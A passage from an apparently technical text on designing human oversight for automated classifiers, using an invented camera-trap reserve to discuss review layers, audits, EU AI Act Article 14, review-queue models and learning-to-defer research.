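Whether anyone notices the first raccoon dog depends on which detections people see, when they see them and what they can still change. Operators often say only that their system has "a human in the loop", which can describe very different arrangements.

### Necessary and corrective roles

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort human roles by what would happen without the person. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output until that person acts. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

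If the person reviewing a system's decisions has fallen asleep, a system that needs approval does nothing, whereas a system that allows ten seconds for a veto goes ahead. An influential scale of automation levels places these two designs only one step apart in machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between them.

They also distinguish three timings of correction:

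- During operation, the person can act before the output takes effect. The delay may be long. If the reserve released each day's labels at midnight so that a ranger could look through them first, the ranger would still be correcting during operation.
- Afterwards, the person reads the logs and changes how the system will treat later inputs.
- In advance, the person sets limits on what the system may do and revises them in the light of experience. Emergency braking in a car happens too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

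Human-over-the-loop, the middle degree in Singapore's framework, therefore means that the system produces its outputs without waiting for anyone's answer, and a person can correct it at one or more of these times.

A system that refers some inputs to people can have them in the loop for some decisions and over the loop for others. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. If the reserve's threshold again rejects 5% of known detections and half of the unseen ones, staff are over the loop for the 9,455 detections a day that the system accepts. For the 545 it rejects, their role depends on what happens if they do not answer. They are still over the loop if an unanswered detection enters the records as "unclassified" after a day, but in the loop if it enters only once someone has named it.

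Requiring a person to approve every output may provide no oversight. A person who had to approve 10,000 detections in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each. Someone who clicks "approve" without looking prevents no errors, even though every output needs their approval. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the system and to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They also hold that oversight is always a corrective role, and that someone who both approves outputs and oversees the system has two roles. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, because an approver who refuses bad outputs also reduces risk.

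How often people agree with a system does not show whether they are using their own judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed Viogén's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the recommendations were right 95% of the time, careful officers might agree just as often as careless ones. A better test is to plant cases with known answers, as X-ray screening does by projecting fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals.

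### The layers of review

Suppose a "fox" label in the reserve also opens a feeder with medicated bait that may be unsafe for other animals. The table shows one way to arrange the review, using invented numbers and time limits.

| Layer | Trigger | Information shown | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Rejection score at or below the threshold | None, but the system stores the image, scores and threshold | None | The label stands |
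| Referral | Rejection score above the threshold | Image, neighbouring frames, place and time; the classifier's label only after the reviewer has answered | 24 hours | The detection becomes "unclassified" |
| Second reviewer or specialist | The first reviewer is unsure or names a species outside the list | The same, without the first reviewer's answer | 7 days | It stays "unclassified" and goes to another specialist |
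| Stop or take over | A reviewer reports possible harm, or rejections suddenly rise | Feeder status, recent images and labels | 10 minutes | The feeder locks itself |
| Random audit | A lottery picks 200 accepted detections a day | As for referral | 7 days | The report lists the detection as unchecked |
| Threshold change | The audit finds too many errors | Errors and referrals at the old and proposed thresholds | 14 days | The old threshold stays, and the manager gets an alert |
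| New class | Reviewers have confirmed 30 examples | The examples, and test results for old and new classes | Next monthly update | The class stays off the list, and the system keeps the examples |

An automated system refers cases to people only if its designers have built in a way to do so. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over atypical cases. Without a way to refer them, a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on.

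Designers also need to choose carefully what the system records when no reviewer answers a referral in time. If it filed the classifier's best guess after 24 hours, inputs the classifier had rejected would be accepted without review whenever reviewers fell behind. Filing them as "unclassified" loses information but adds no false record.

The EDPS recommends giving operators a confidence score and a rationale for each output, and suggests that, where time allows, they record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The reserve can do both by showing the label, score and rationale only after the reviewer has answered. Reviewers may still gradually lose their independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that they have come to see risk in the system's terms. A ranger who learned to recognise foxes from the classifier's labels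 might likewise accept a raccoon dog that it labels as a fox.

A second reviewer can check the first one's answer or judge the case without knowing it. The EDPS considers the first arrangement suitable for slow, deliberate decisions. The second arrangement keeps the reviewers' judgements independent, but every case then needs a full second judgement. In the reserve, this adds little work because only cases that the first reviewer could not settle go further. Adding a reviewer can also weaken responsibility. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between its two official overseers. Recording each reviewer's answer separately should help keep responsibility clear.

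People who are formally allowed to stop a system may not be free to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and client advisers could officially override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In the reserve, a ranger should be able to lock a feeder without having to justify it first. Staff should also set a nightly limit on how much bait a feeder releases, since it can open and close before anyone reacts.

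### Auditing what the system accepted

Only the random audit checks for confident errors. The other layers begin a review after a high rejection score, a report or an earlier finding, and a raccoon dog classified as a fox with 94% confidence produces none of these.

At the threshold above, 50 of the 9,455 accepted detections a day come from unseen classes, so a daily random audit of 200 would find about one of them. If raccoon dogs account for 20 of the 50, the audit has a 35% chance of picking at least one on a given day and a 95% chance within a week. A species that passed a camera once a month would take much longer to find.

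The EDPS lists two main weaknesses of sampling. Reviewers see a decision only after it has taken effect, when it may already have caused harm, and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. As a partial remedy, it proposes sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. This is a sensible way to find errors quickly, but an audit of only low-confidence cases would miss errors made with high confidence.

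A compromise is to sample at different rates and correct for them. Suppose 1,000 of the accepted detections have scores just below the threshold. The reserve could audit 100 of these and 100 of the other 8,455. Each error found in the first group would then count as 10 errors, and each one in the second as about 85. The estimate is unbiased because every accepted detection has a known chance of selection, but a single error in the second group can change it a lot.

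The auditors should preferably not be the people who answer referrals. Baum and Laux point out that someone who takes part in a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. If the staff is too small to separate the two roles, they suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern and using tools that show where the reviewer disagrees with an outside benchmark.

Auditors also need to know that their findings have consequences. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors as they spent three months checking an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors disliked that they couldn't see any effect from their corrections. A redesigned interface let them filter the conversations and share findings with each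 other. This made the work more stimulating and sociable, but the tutors still doubted whether their corrections mattered. The study was small and involved no sensors, but checking stored camera-trap labels is similar work. The reserve could send its auditors a monthly list of what changed because of them. It should not let them choose which detections to audit, even though that would be more interesting, because the sample would no longer be random.

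### One photograph's path through the layers

On a Monday night, a camera in the reserve photographs a raccoon dog. The rejection score is just below the threshold, so the system labels the animal a fox and opens the feeder, and nobody sees the photograph.

On Tuesday, the lottery selects the photograph for the audit. On Thursday, an auditor who cannot see the system's label writes "raccoon dog?". The system then shows its label, "fox". Because the two disagree, the photograph goes to the referral layer, which it skipped on Monday. A reviewer who has seen neither answer is unsure, so the photograph goes to a specialist, who confirms the following Tuesday that the animal is a raccoon dog.

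The duty ranger locks the feeder at that camera within minutes of the specialist's answer, but by then eight days have passed and the feeder has probably opened for raccoon dogs many times. The audit could not have prevented this. The ranger could have shortened the delay by locking the feeder on Thursday, when the auditor first raised a doubt.

The staff next check stored scores and find that a threshold low enough to reject most raccoon dogs would also reject 40% of foxes, or 1,200 a day if the reserve records 3,000 foxes a day. They therefore lower the threshold only for "fox" labels at the two cameras where raccoon dogs have appeared. They also search the archive for "fox" records whose features resemble those of the confirmed animal. Within two weeks, reviewers have confirmed 30 raccoon dogs, enough to propose a new class.

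### How reviewed unknowns become new classes

Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), gave this cycle its name and a formal definition. At time $t$, the system knows a set of classes $K_t$ and gives any input that fits none of them the temporary label 0. People then label the inputs collected under 0. If they find $m$ new classes, the system adds them to its list:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t \cup \{c_1, \dots, c_m\}$$

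The system also learns $m$ new recognition functions, one for each new class, without rebuilding the old ones. Each new function has to limit open space risk so that a class for raccoon dogs, for example, does not extend to the next unfamiliar animal. Bendale and Boult thought every step should ideally be automated, but they assumed that people do the labelling.

Incremental learning mattered in 2015 partly because training a network with 1,000 classes took five or six days of processor time. It still matters on small devices in the field. *OpenSense* (2023) describes a framework that learns new classes on the sensing device, without a powerful server, and schedules the sensors to leave time and energy for learning.

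The cycle starts only with inputs the system rejects. Raccoon dogs that the system accepts as foxes never receive the label 0, so the reserve has to add the audit's findings to the collection.

Bendale and Boult note that adding classes also shifts the softmax-style probabilities of existing ones. For example, the fox photograph scores 4, 1 and 0 for fox, badger and deer, which softmax converts to a 94% probability of "fox". If the updated classifier keeps these scores and gives the photograph a score of 3 for raccoon dog, the probability of "fox" falls to 70%. A system that answers only at 90% or above would now reject the photograph, so staff have to set the threshold again after each update.

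The new label also needs checking for a while. If the reserve photographs 3,000 foxes and 20 raccoon dogs a day, and the classifier mistakes 1% of foxes for raccoon dogs, it will report 30 false raccoon dogs and at most 20 real ones. Referring every "raccoon dog" to a person for the first few months would add about 50 cases a day and keep these mistakes out of the records. Staff can also run the updated classifier on old "fox" records and review any whose label changes.

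Reviewers can label only part of what the system collects. In a common method for choosing that part, called active learning, people label the inputs about which the classifier is most uncertain. This works well when every input belongs to a known class, because labels for uncertain inputs help the classifier where it is weak. When some inputs belong to unseen classes, the method can waste most of the reviewers' effort. The fallen umbrella goes to the front of the queue because the classifier is as uncertain as it can be, with a third of the probability on each species, while the raccoon dog goes to the back because the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being a fox.

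Labeling the umbrella neither adds a species the reserve wants to count nor helps the classifier separate foxes from badgers. Suppose a windy week produces 300 photographs of moving grass and 20 of raccoon dogs. If the classifier is more uncertain about the grass than about the raccoon dogs, a person who labels the 100 most uncertain photographs will see only grass. Software could instead group the photographs by their features, and a person could label five from each group. If the grouping were perfect, ten labels would be enough to identify both groups, and the person could mark the grass as irrelevant. In practice the grouping would be imperfect, and an unseen species that resembles foxes could end up in a group of blurred foxes.

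### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A network that only names animals would probably not count as high-risk. If the reserve used the same cameras to identify people by their faces, it might be operating a remote biometric identification system, for which Article 14 has a special rule.

Under the general rules, in the amended text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

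- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

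These powers are mostly corrective. Article 14 itself does not require a system to reject or refer unfamiliar inputs, and it does not mention auditing outputs that nobody questioned.

Under the special rule, the operator of a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a mistaken identification could lead to an arrest without this check.

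In Baum and Laux's terms, the two people are necessary for the action, so no action follows if nobody answers, although the system can produce the identification without them. The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the article does not say whether the second person may know the first one's answer. The rule requires two people to check when the system has accepted a stranger as an enrolled person, but it does not require anyone to check when the system has rejected an enrolled person as unknown.

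None of this applies yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on these dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
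| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the standards meant to help developers comply were still unfinished in October 2026. Systems in use before the rules apply generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private operator could therefore keep using an existing face-recognition system for years without the two-person check.

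### Judging oversight by its results

The EDPS paper of September 2025 gives advice and states that it offers no legal interpretation. It covers automated decisions made with or without AI. It goes further than Article 14 on working conditions and says organisations should give reviewers enough time, stable employment and freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences. It also warns that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system, and that relying on oversight may lead organisations to neglect testing. A poor classifier at the reserve therefore needs better training as well as more reviewers.

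Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Article 14 has the same aim, but its detailed list covers what people must be able to do, and a developer can provide for that without showing that oversight prevented any harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: people can take over when the system reaches its limits, detect its errors, or achieve better results with the system than either would alone. Referral serves the first purpose, and the audit serves the second. To show the third, the reserve would have to compare the combined results with those of the classifier alone and of people alone.

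The framework divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with patterns over many outputs, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. At the reserve, real-time oversight covers referral, second review and the power to lock the feeder, while systemic oversight covers the audit, the threshold and new classes. The invented plan has no compliance layer but would need one if the cameras began to identify people.

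Gaube and colleagues also write that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Without the audit, overseers would not have the information they need to catch confident errors.

The oversight template was tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped identify unclear responsibilities, but these were planning exercises, so they do not show that the resulting oversight would prevent harm. The template covers who has authority, how often monitoring takes place and how cases are escalated. It has no separate entry for what the system does when a reviewer fails to respond, and Article 14 sets no general rule for that either.

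## How many cases can reviewers take before the queue fails?

With a false rejection rate of 5% and 80% of unseen animals caught, the reserve's system sends 575 detections a day to people, or about 24 an hour. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and clears 30 an hour. That looks like enough, but referrals arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue still forms. In the simplest queue model, with $\lambda$ referrals an hour and a reviewer who can clear $\mu$, the mean time from referral to answer is

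$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Referrals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 30 or more | 100% | grows without limit | – |

A small change in the classifier can move the reserve down this table. If the false rejection rate rose from 5% to 6.2%, referrals would reach 29 an hour. At 8%, the rate the WiFi gesture system reached when its designers aimed for 5%, the backlog would grow by about 150 cases a day.

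The model assumes that referrals arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that reviewers take cases in order and never pause, and that the rates have held long enough for the queue to settle. The spread of review times matters little. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time from referral to the end of review, at 24 referrals an hour, would be 6 minutes instead of 10, and the limit would still be 30 an hour. The assumption of a constant arrival rate matters much more. If two thirds of the referrals came during eight hours of darkness, they would arrive at 48 an hour, and about 140 cases would be waiting at dawn, which would take another eight hours to clear.

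Capacity also depends on how much time reviewers spend fixing errors that escape review. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this work when it counts all the human attention that a case uses. Suppose one answer in ten contains a mistake that later takes the reviewer five minutes to fix. The average case then takes 2.5 minutes instead of two, so the reviewer can handle only 24 an hour and the reserve has no spare capacity.

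*SARC* (2026), a framework for supervising AI agents, applies a queue model with several reviewers to human oversight. Under this framework, a referral is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be reversed. The designer then has to add reviewers, refer fewer cases or block the action. At 29 referrals an hour, adding a second reviewer would cut the mean time to a decision from 60 minutes to under three. Many answers can still be late even when the average is acceptable. With one reviewer and 24 referrals an hour, the mean wait before a review starts is eight minutes, but 29% of cases wait more than ten. *SARC* therefore also requires the system to treat an action as denied if nobody can answer in time, so in the reserve the feeder would stay shut.

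### When every sensor refers at once

An unseen event is the worst case for a review queue because it breaks the assumption that referrals arrive independently. Suppose smoke drifts over the reserve and 200 cameras each refer a photograph within one minute. An average minute brings 0.4 referrals, so 200 is practically impossible under the model. The last of the 200 waits almost seven hours. Since the reviewer can clear only six more cases an hour than normally arrive, the backlog lasts about 33 hours, during which another 800 referrals arrive. These 1,000 cases wait more than three hours on average.

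A burst of 200 referrals adds only 0.1% to the year's total, so a staffing plan based on yearly averages would not account for it. Clearing the burst within an hour would take eight reviewers. The system could instead group referrals from the same minute and show them as one case, though reviewers might then miss an unrelated animal in the group. People who assist driverless cars remotely face the same problem when a power cut triggers help requests from many cars at once.

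Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a classifier that switches at random between reliable and degraded states, so it needs the most review when it is working worst. They prove that the best policy refers cases above a risk threshold that rises as the backlog grows and falls when the classifier degrades. If workload and degradation are together too high, no policy can both maintain safety standards and keep the queue finite. If an influx of new species raised the reserve's base rate of unseen classes to 20%, the system would reject 2,000 detections a day, but even two reviewers working around the clock could clear only 1,440.

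Two of Wang and Rachev's assumptions are doubtful for unseen classes. They assume that the classifier's current state is known, but a change in rejection scores takes time to detect and doesn't show what caused it. They also assume that degradation does the most harm to cases that already look risky, but much of the harm from an influx of raccoon dogs would be in cases the classifier confidently labels "fox".

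### Learning to defer

A referral is worthwhile only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the classifier. Learning to defer means training or tuning a rule that makes this comparison for each input. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) set out the standard version in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. If $e_j(x)$ is the answer that expert $j$ would give to input $x$, $y$ is the true label and $\beta_j$ is the fee for consulting that expert, the best choice is

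$$r(x) = \arg\min_j \; \bigl[\,P(e_j(x) \ne y \mid x) + \beta_j\,\bigr]$$

The classifier can be one of the experts, with a fee of zero. Suppose an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.10:

| Photograph | Classifier's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Cost of accepting | Cost of referring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal at night | 55% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.50 | Accept |
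| Young badger in daylight | 75% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.12 | Refer |

The rule refers the photograph the classifier is more confident about, but not the blurred one. No threshold on confidence alone could do this.

Some methods train the classifier and the referral rule together and don't penalise the classifier for mistakes on inputs that go to people, so it can specialise in the inputs it keeps. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a classifier will be at its worst on the cases people normally take. If reviewers are absent or overloaded, it has to classify those cases anyway. This is a strong reason to train the classifier and the referral rule separately in a sensing system, where reviewers are most likely to be overloaded during an unusual event.

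Learning to defer does not by itself solve unseen classes. If the deferral rule has learned from known species that "fox, 94%" is usually right, it will accept that label for a raccoon dog instead of sending the case to a reviewer. Training the rule also requires examples of reviewers' answers, and there are none for species that nobody has yet seen in the reserve.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

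The fee $\beta_j$ is usually constant, which suits a service that charges per case. With a fixed team, a referral also delays every case behind it, so an accurate fee would depend on how many cases are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show how badly a fixed threshold can do. In their example, one social media post arrives in each period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. All the posts are of the same type and have the same score, so a fixed threshold refers either all of them or none. Referring none wastes the reviewer's time. Referring all makes the queue grow until reviews come too late to matter. The best policy is to refer about half, and their rule does this by checking the queue. It refers a post of type $k$ if

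$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

where $r_k$ is the expected loss per period without a review, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods for which the post matters, $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $r = 0.2$, $\ell = 400$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the left side is 4, so the system refers a new post only if at most four are waiting. In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, this rule came close to an idealised benchmark. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changes in staffing.

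In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best threshold for each backlog. Their system answers questions with a language model and can refer a question to human experts. At most one question arrives per round. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the system refers the question in round $t$ and 0 if it accepts the model's answer, let $Y_t$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $B_t$ be the number of questions waiting. The cost of the round is

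$$c_t = c_{\text{wait}}\,B_t + c_{\text{review}}\,A_t + c_{\text{error}}\,(1-A_t)(1-Y_t)$$

The system groups answers by confidence level. If answers at level $j$ are correct with probability $h_j$, accepting one has an expected cost of $c_{\text{error}}(1-h_j)$. Referring it has a marginal cost $M_t(b)$ when $b$ questions are waiting, which consists of the review fee and the expected increase in all future costs. The system should therefore refer when

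$$h_j < 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

Saketos and colleagues proved that $M_t(b)$ never falls as the backlog grows, so the accuracy threshold never rises. In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, each waiting question costs 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. In the last round, when no later questions can be delayed, the marginal cost is

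$$M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03 \times \frac{b + 0.65}{0.35}$$

The fraction is the number of rounds that the referred question will spend waiting.

| Questions already waiting | Expected rounds of waiting | Marginal cost of referral | Refer if accuracy is below | An answer with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% | Refer |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.73 | 27% | Accept |

In earlier rounds the threshold is never above 69%, because a referral can also hold up questions that have yet to arrive.

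The experiments used school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA), not sensor data. The language model Qwen3-4B answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The table gives the extra cost over 100,000 questions, compared with a policy given the true accuracies from the start. KL-PBD is the researchers' method, and KL-PBD+ is a version that stops being cautious sooner.

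| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Takes the stated confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns, but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue did little harm on school mathematics, where the model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed help. On the medical questions, it added 0.076 to the average loss per question, about the same as 7.6 more errors per hundred. Taking confidence at face value failed there because confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, and even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. On competition mathematics, however, the same approach beat the basic version of KL-PBD, so learning from scratch does not always make up for its initial losses.

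The same queueing calculations should apply to camera traps, but when the queue is long, the reserve can file doubtful detections as "unclassified" instead of accepting their labels. The model of Saketos and colleagues leaves out this option. With it, the reserve can lower the confidence threshold below which it asks a person as the queue grows, without changing the threshold for accepting a label.

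### Labels only for referred cases

A system that learns from its reviewers gets true labels only for the cases it refers, a problem known as selective feedback. Suppose answers at some confidence level are right half the time, and the system should accept them only if their accuracy is at least 69%. The first three reviewed answers have a one-in-eight chance of all being correct. If they are, a system that relies on the average so far would estimate 100% accuracy and accept every later answer at that level. Once the reviewers had finished any cases still in the queue, the system would get no new labels to correct its estimate.

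KL-PBD avoids this by acting on a low estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as evidence accumulates. Over a run of 100,000 questions, it would need 39 correct answers in a row before its estimate passed 69%. When Saketos and colleagues replaced the low estimate with a plain average, the extra cost on the medical questions rose from 100 to 2,237.

The order of review can also prevent a system from learning. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The text posts arrive first and fill the queue, and the scheduler always picks from the longer line, so with high probability nobody ever reviews a video. The system therefore has no evidence about videos and leaves them all up. Images of a rare new species could likewise wait unreviewed behind blurred images of foxes. Lykouris and Weng propose giving priority to one case at a time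 whose label would help to settle an uncertain classification.

Both remedies depend on accuracy staying constant, so neither helps if a once-reliable confidence level becomes unreliable. After raccoon dogs arrive, the reserve needs fresh labels for detections marked "fox, 94%", which it can get by auditing a random sample of accepted detections. But auditing 200 a day would bring the total to 775 cases a day, and one reviewer on duty around the clock can clear only 720. Without additional staff time for the audit, the queue would grow by 55 cases a day.

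### Sharing the work among several reviewers

With more than one reviewer, the system must also assign each case to one of them. Suppose ranger A correctly identifies 95% of bat calls and 90% of mammals, while ranger B correctly identifies 60% and 85%. A is better at both, but if there is one case of each kind and each ranger can take only one, A should take the bat call and B the mammal. This gives 1.80 expected correct answers, compared with 1.50 if they swap.

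Alves and colleagues solve this problem for larger teams. One model estimates the chance that the classifier is right, and another estimates the chance that each person is right on each case. The method then assigns cases to minimize the total error cost while keeping everyone within their workload limit. It can learn from records in which only one person reviewed each case, and the operator can change the limits without retraining, for example when someone is off sick. It lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests on fraud detection, although the nine analysts were simulated.

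Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, instead fix the share of cases that each person or model handles in the long run. They proved that the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", a penalty that is higher for those whose time is in greater demand. To estimate the price, the system keeps a running count $Q_a$ for each agent $a$:

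$$Q_a \leftarrow \max(0,\; Q_a + I_a - \alpha_a)$$

Here $I_a$ is 1 if the agent got the latest case and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_a$ is the agent's target share. The system subtracts a multiple of $Q_a$ from the agent's expected accuracy before assigning the next case. If a reviewer's target is 5.75% of detections, one referral raises the count by 0.94, and about 16 detections without a referral bring it back down. The count measures departures from the target, not cases waiting, so a reviewer could be on target for the year and still have a day's backlog.

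These methods make different assumptions about reviewers and arrivals:

| Work | Limit on reviewers | Reviewers' accuracy | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saketos and colleagues | A queue | Always right | At most one per round, at a constant rate |
| Lykouris and Weng | A queue | Always right | At most one per period, at a rate that can vary |
| Alves and colleagues | A maximum for each person | Varies by person and case | A given set of cases |
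| Wu, Kher and Smyth | A long-run share for each person | Varies by person and case | One at a time, independent of each other |

None of the four includes a burst of referrals with a common cause, or reviewers who make more mistakes as their workload grows. Lykouris and Weng come closest to including a burst, since they let the arrival rate jump. However, their guarantee compares the rule with the best the same reviewers could do, and in a large enough burst even the best schedule leaves most cases unreviewed.

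Other recent work does allow reviewers' performance to change, over time in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and with workload in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). The fatigue model draws on a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. If the accuracy of the reserve's reviewers fell by the same amount, a photograph that the classifier gets right 70% of the time might be worth referring at the start of a shift but not after 100 cases, which take less than three and a half hours. The smoke would make this worse because it would leave whoever was on duty without a break for 33 hours.

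## Do reviewers get the referred cases right?

The queue rules of Saketos and colleagues and of Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested 198 people on camera-trap photographs that a model had referred to them. Participants were right only about 60% of the time, and less often when they could see the model's guess.

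### The camera-trap experiment

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project where volunteers label wildlife pictures. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A model scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. The system accepts the model's answer when the score is low or high, and refers pictures with scores in a middle range to people. Bondi and colleagues set that range so that the system referred about 1% of pictures.

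They estimate that this would cut a month's review from about 302 hours to 3. The 302 hours appears to allow ten seconds for each of 109,000 pictures, although they estimate that an easy picture takes one second. At one second for easy pictures and ten for hard ones, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, so the saving is closer to tenfold than to a hundredfold.

The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it referred, so the rule did refer pictures the model was more likely to get wrong. But out of 100,000 pictures, the model would get about 2,180 wrong among those it kept and 420 among those it referred, so even perfect reviewers would correct only about a sixth of its errors.

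The participants, recruited online, first practised on ten examples, in one of which the model was wrong. Each then judged 80 referred pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal", with 20 pictures in each of four conditions:

| Information shown with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56% |
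| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages reported by Bondi and colleagues, who suggest that the deferral message helped because people expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder. However, the researchers did not record how long people looked at the pictures.

Compared with showing no message, showing people the model's guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the guess was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when it was right. On pictures that the model had misjudged, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

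This asymmetry arises because people and the model tend to err on the same pictures. When people could not see the guess, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. Distant or camouflaged animals, for example, are difficult for both. With no message, people's answers already matched the model's 69.6% of the time when it was right but only 44.9% of the time when it was wrong, so there was more room for a wrong guess to mislead people than for a correct guess to help them.

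The model scored 50% in the experiment because the researchers chose equal numbers of pictures in which it had found an animal, missed an animal, recognised an empty scene or raised a false alarm. They did this to compare right and wrong guesses fairly, but it means that comparing people's 61.9% with the model's 50% exaggerates what people add. On referred pictures in general, the model is right 57.7% of the time. With that share of right guesses, people would score about 60%, only about two points better than the model.

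Bondi and colleagues do not expect these exact effects to hold for other datasets, other uses or more expert reviewers. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same test. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the four conditions affected them somewhat differently.

An operator should not estimate reviewers' accuracy on referred cases from their accuracy on ordinary ones. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time on a general mix of Serengeti pictures, whereas the experiment covered only pictures that were ambiguous to the model. A raccoon dog photographed in daylight may get an uncertain result from a classifier that has no class for it and still be easy to identify for a ranger who knows the species. The reserve should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy separately on ambiguous inputs and on unseen classes.

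### When a system withholds part of its answer

Hiding a doubtful prediction can cause new errors if the system still shows its other predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat cases of acute breathing failure based on real hospital patients. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a model gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong ones with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

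| Situation | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

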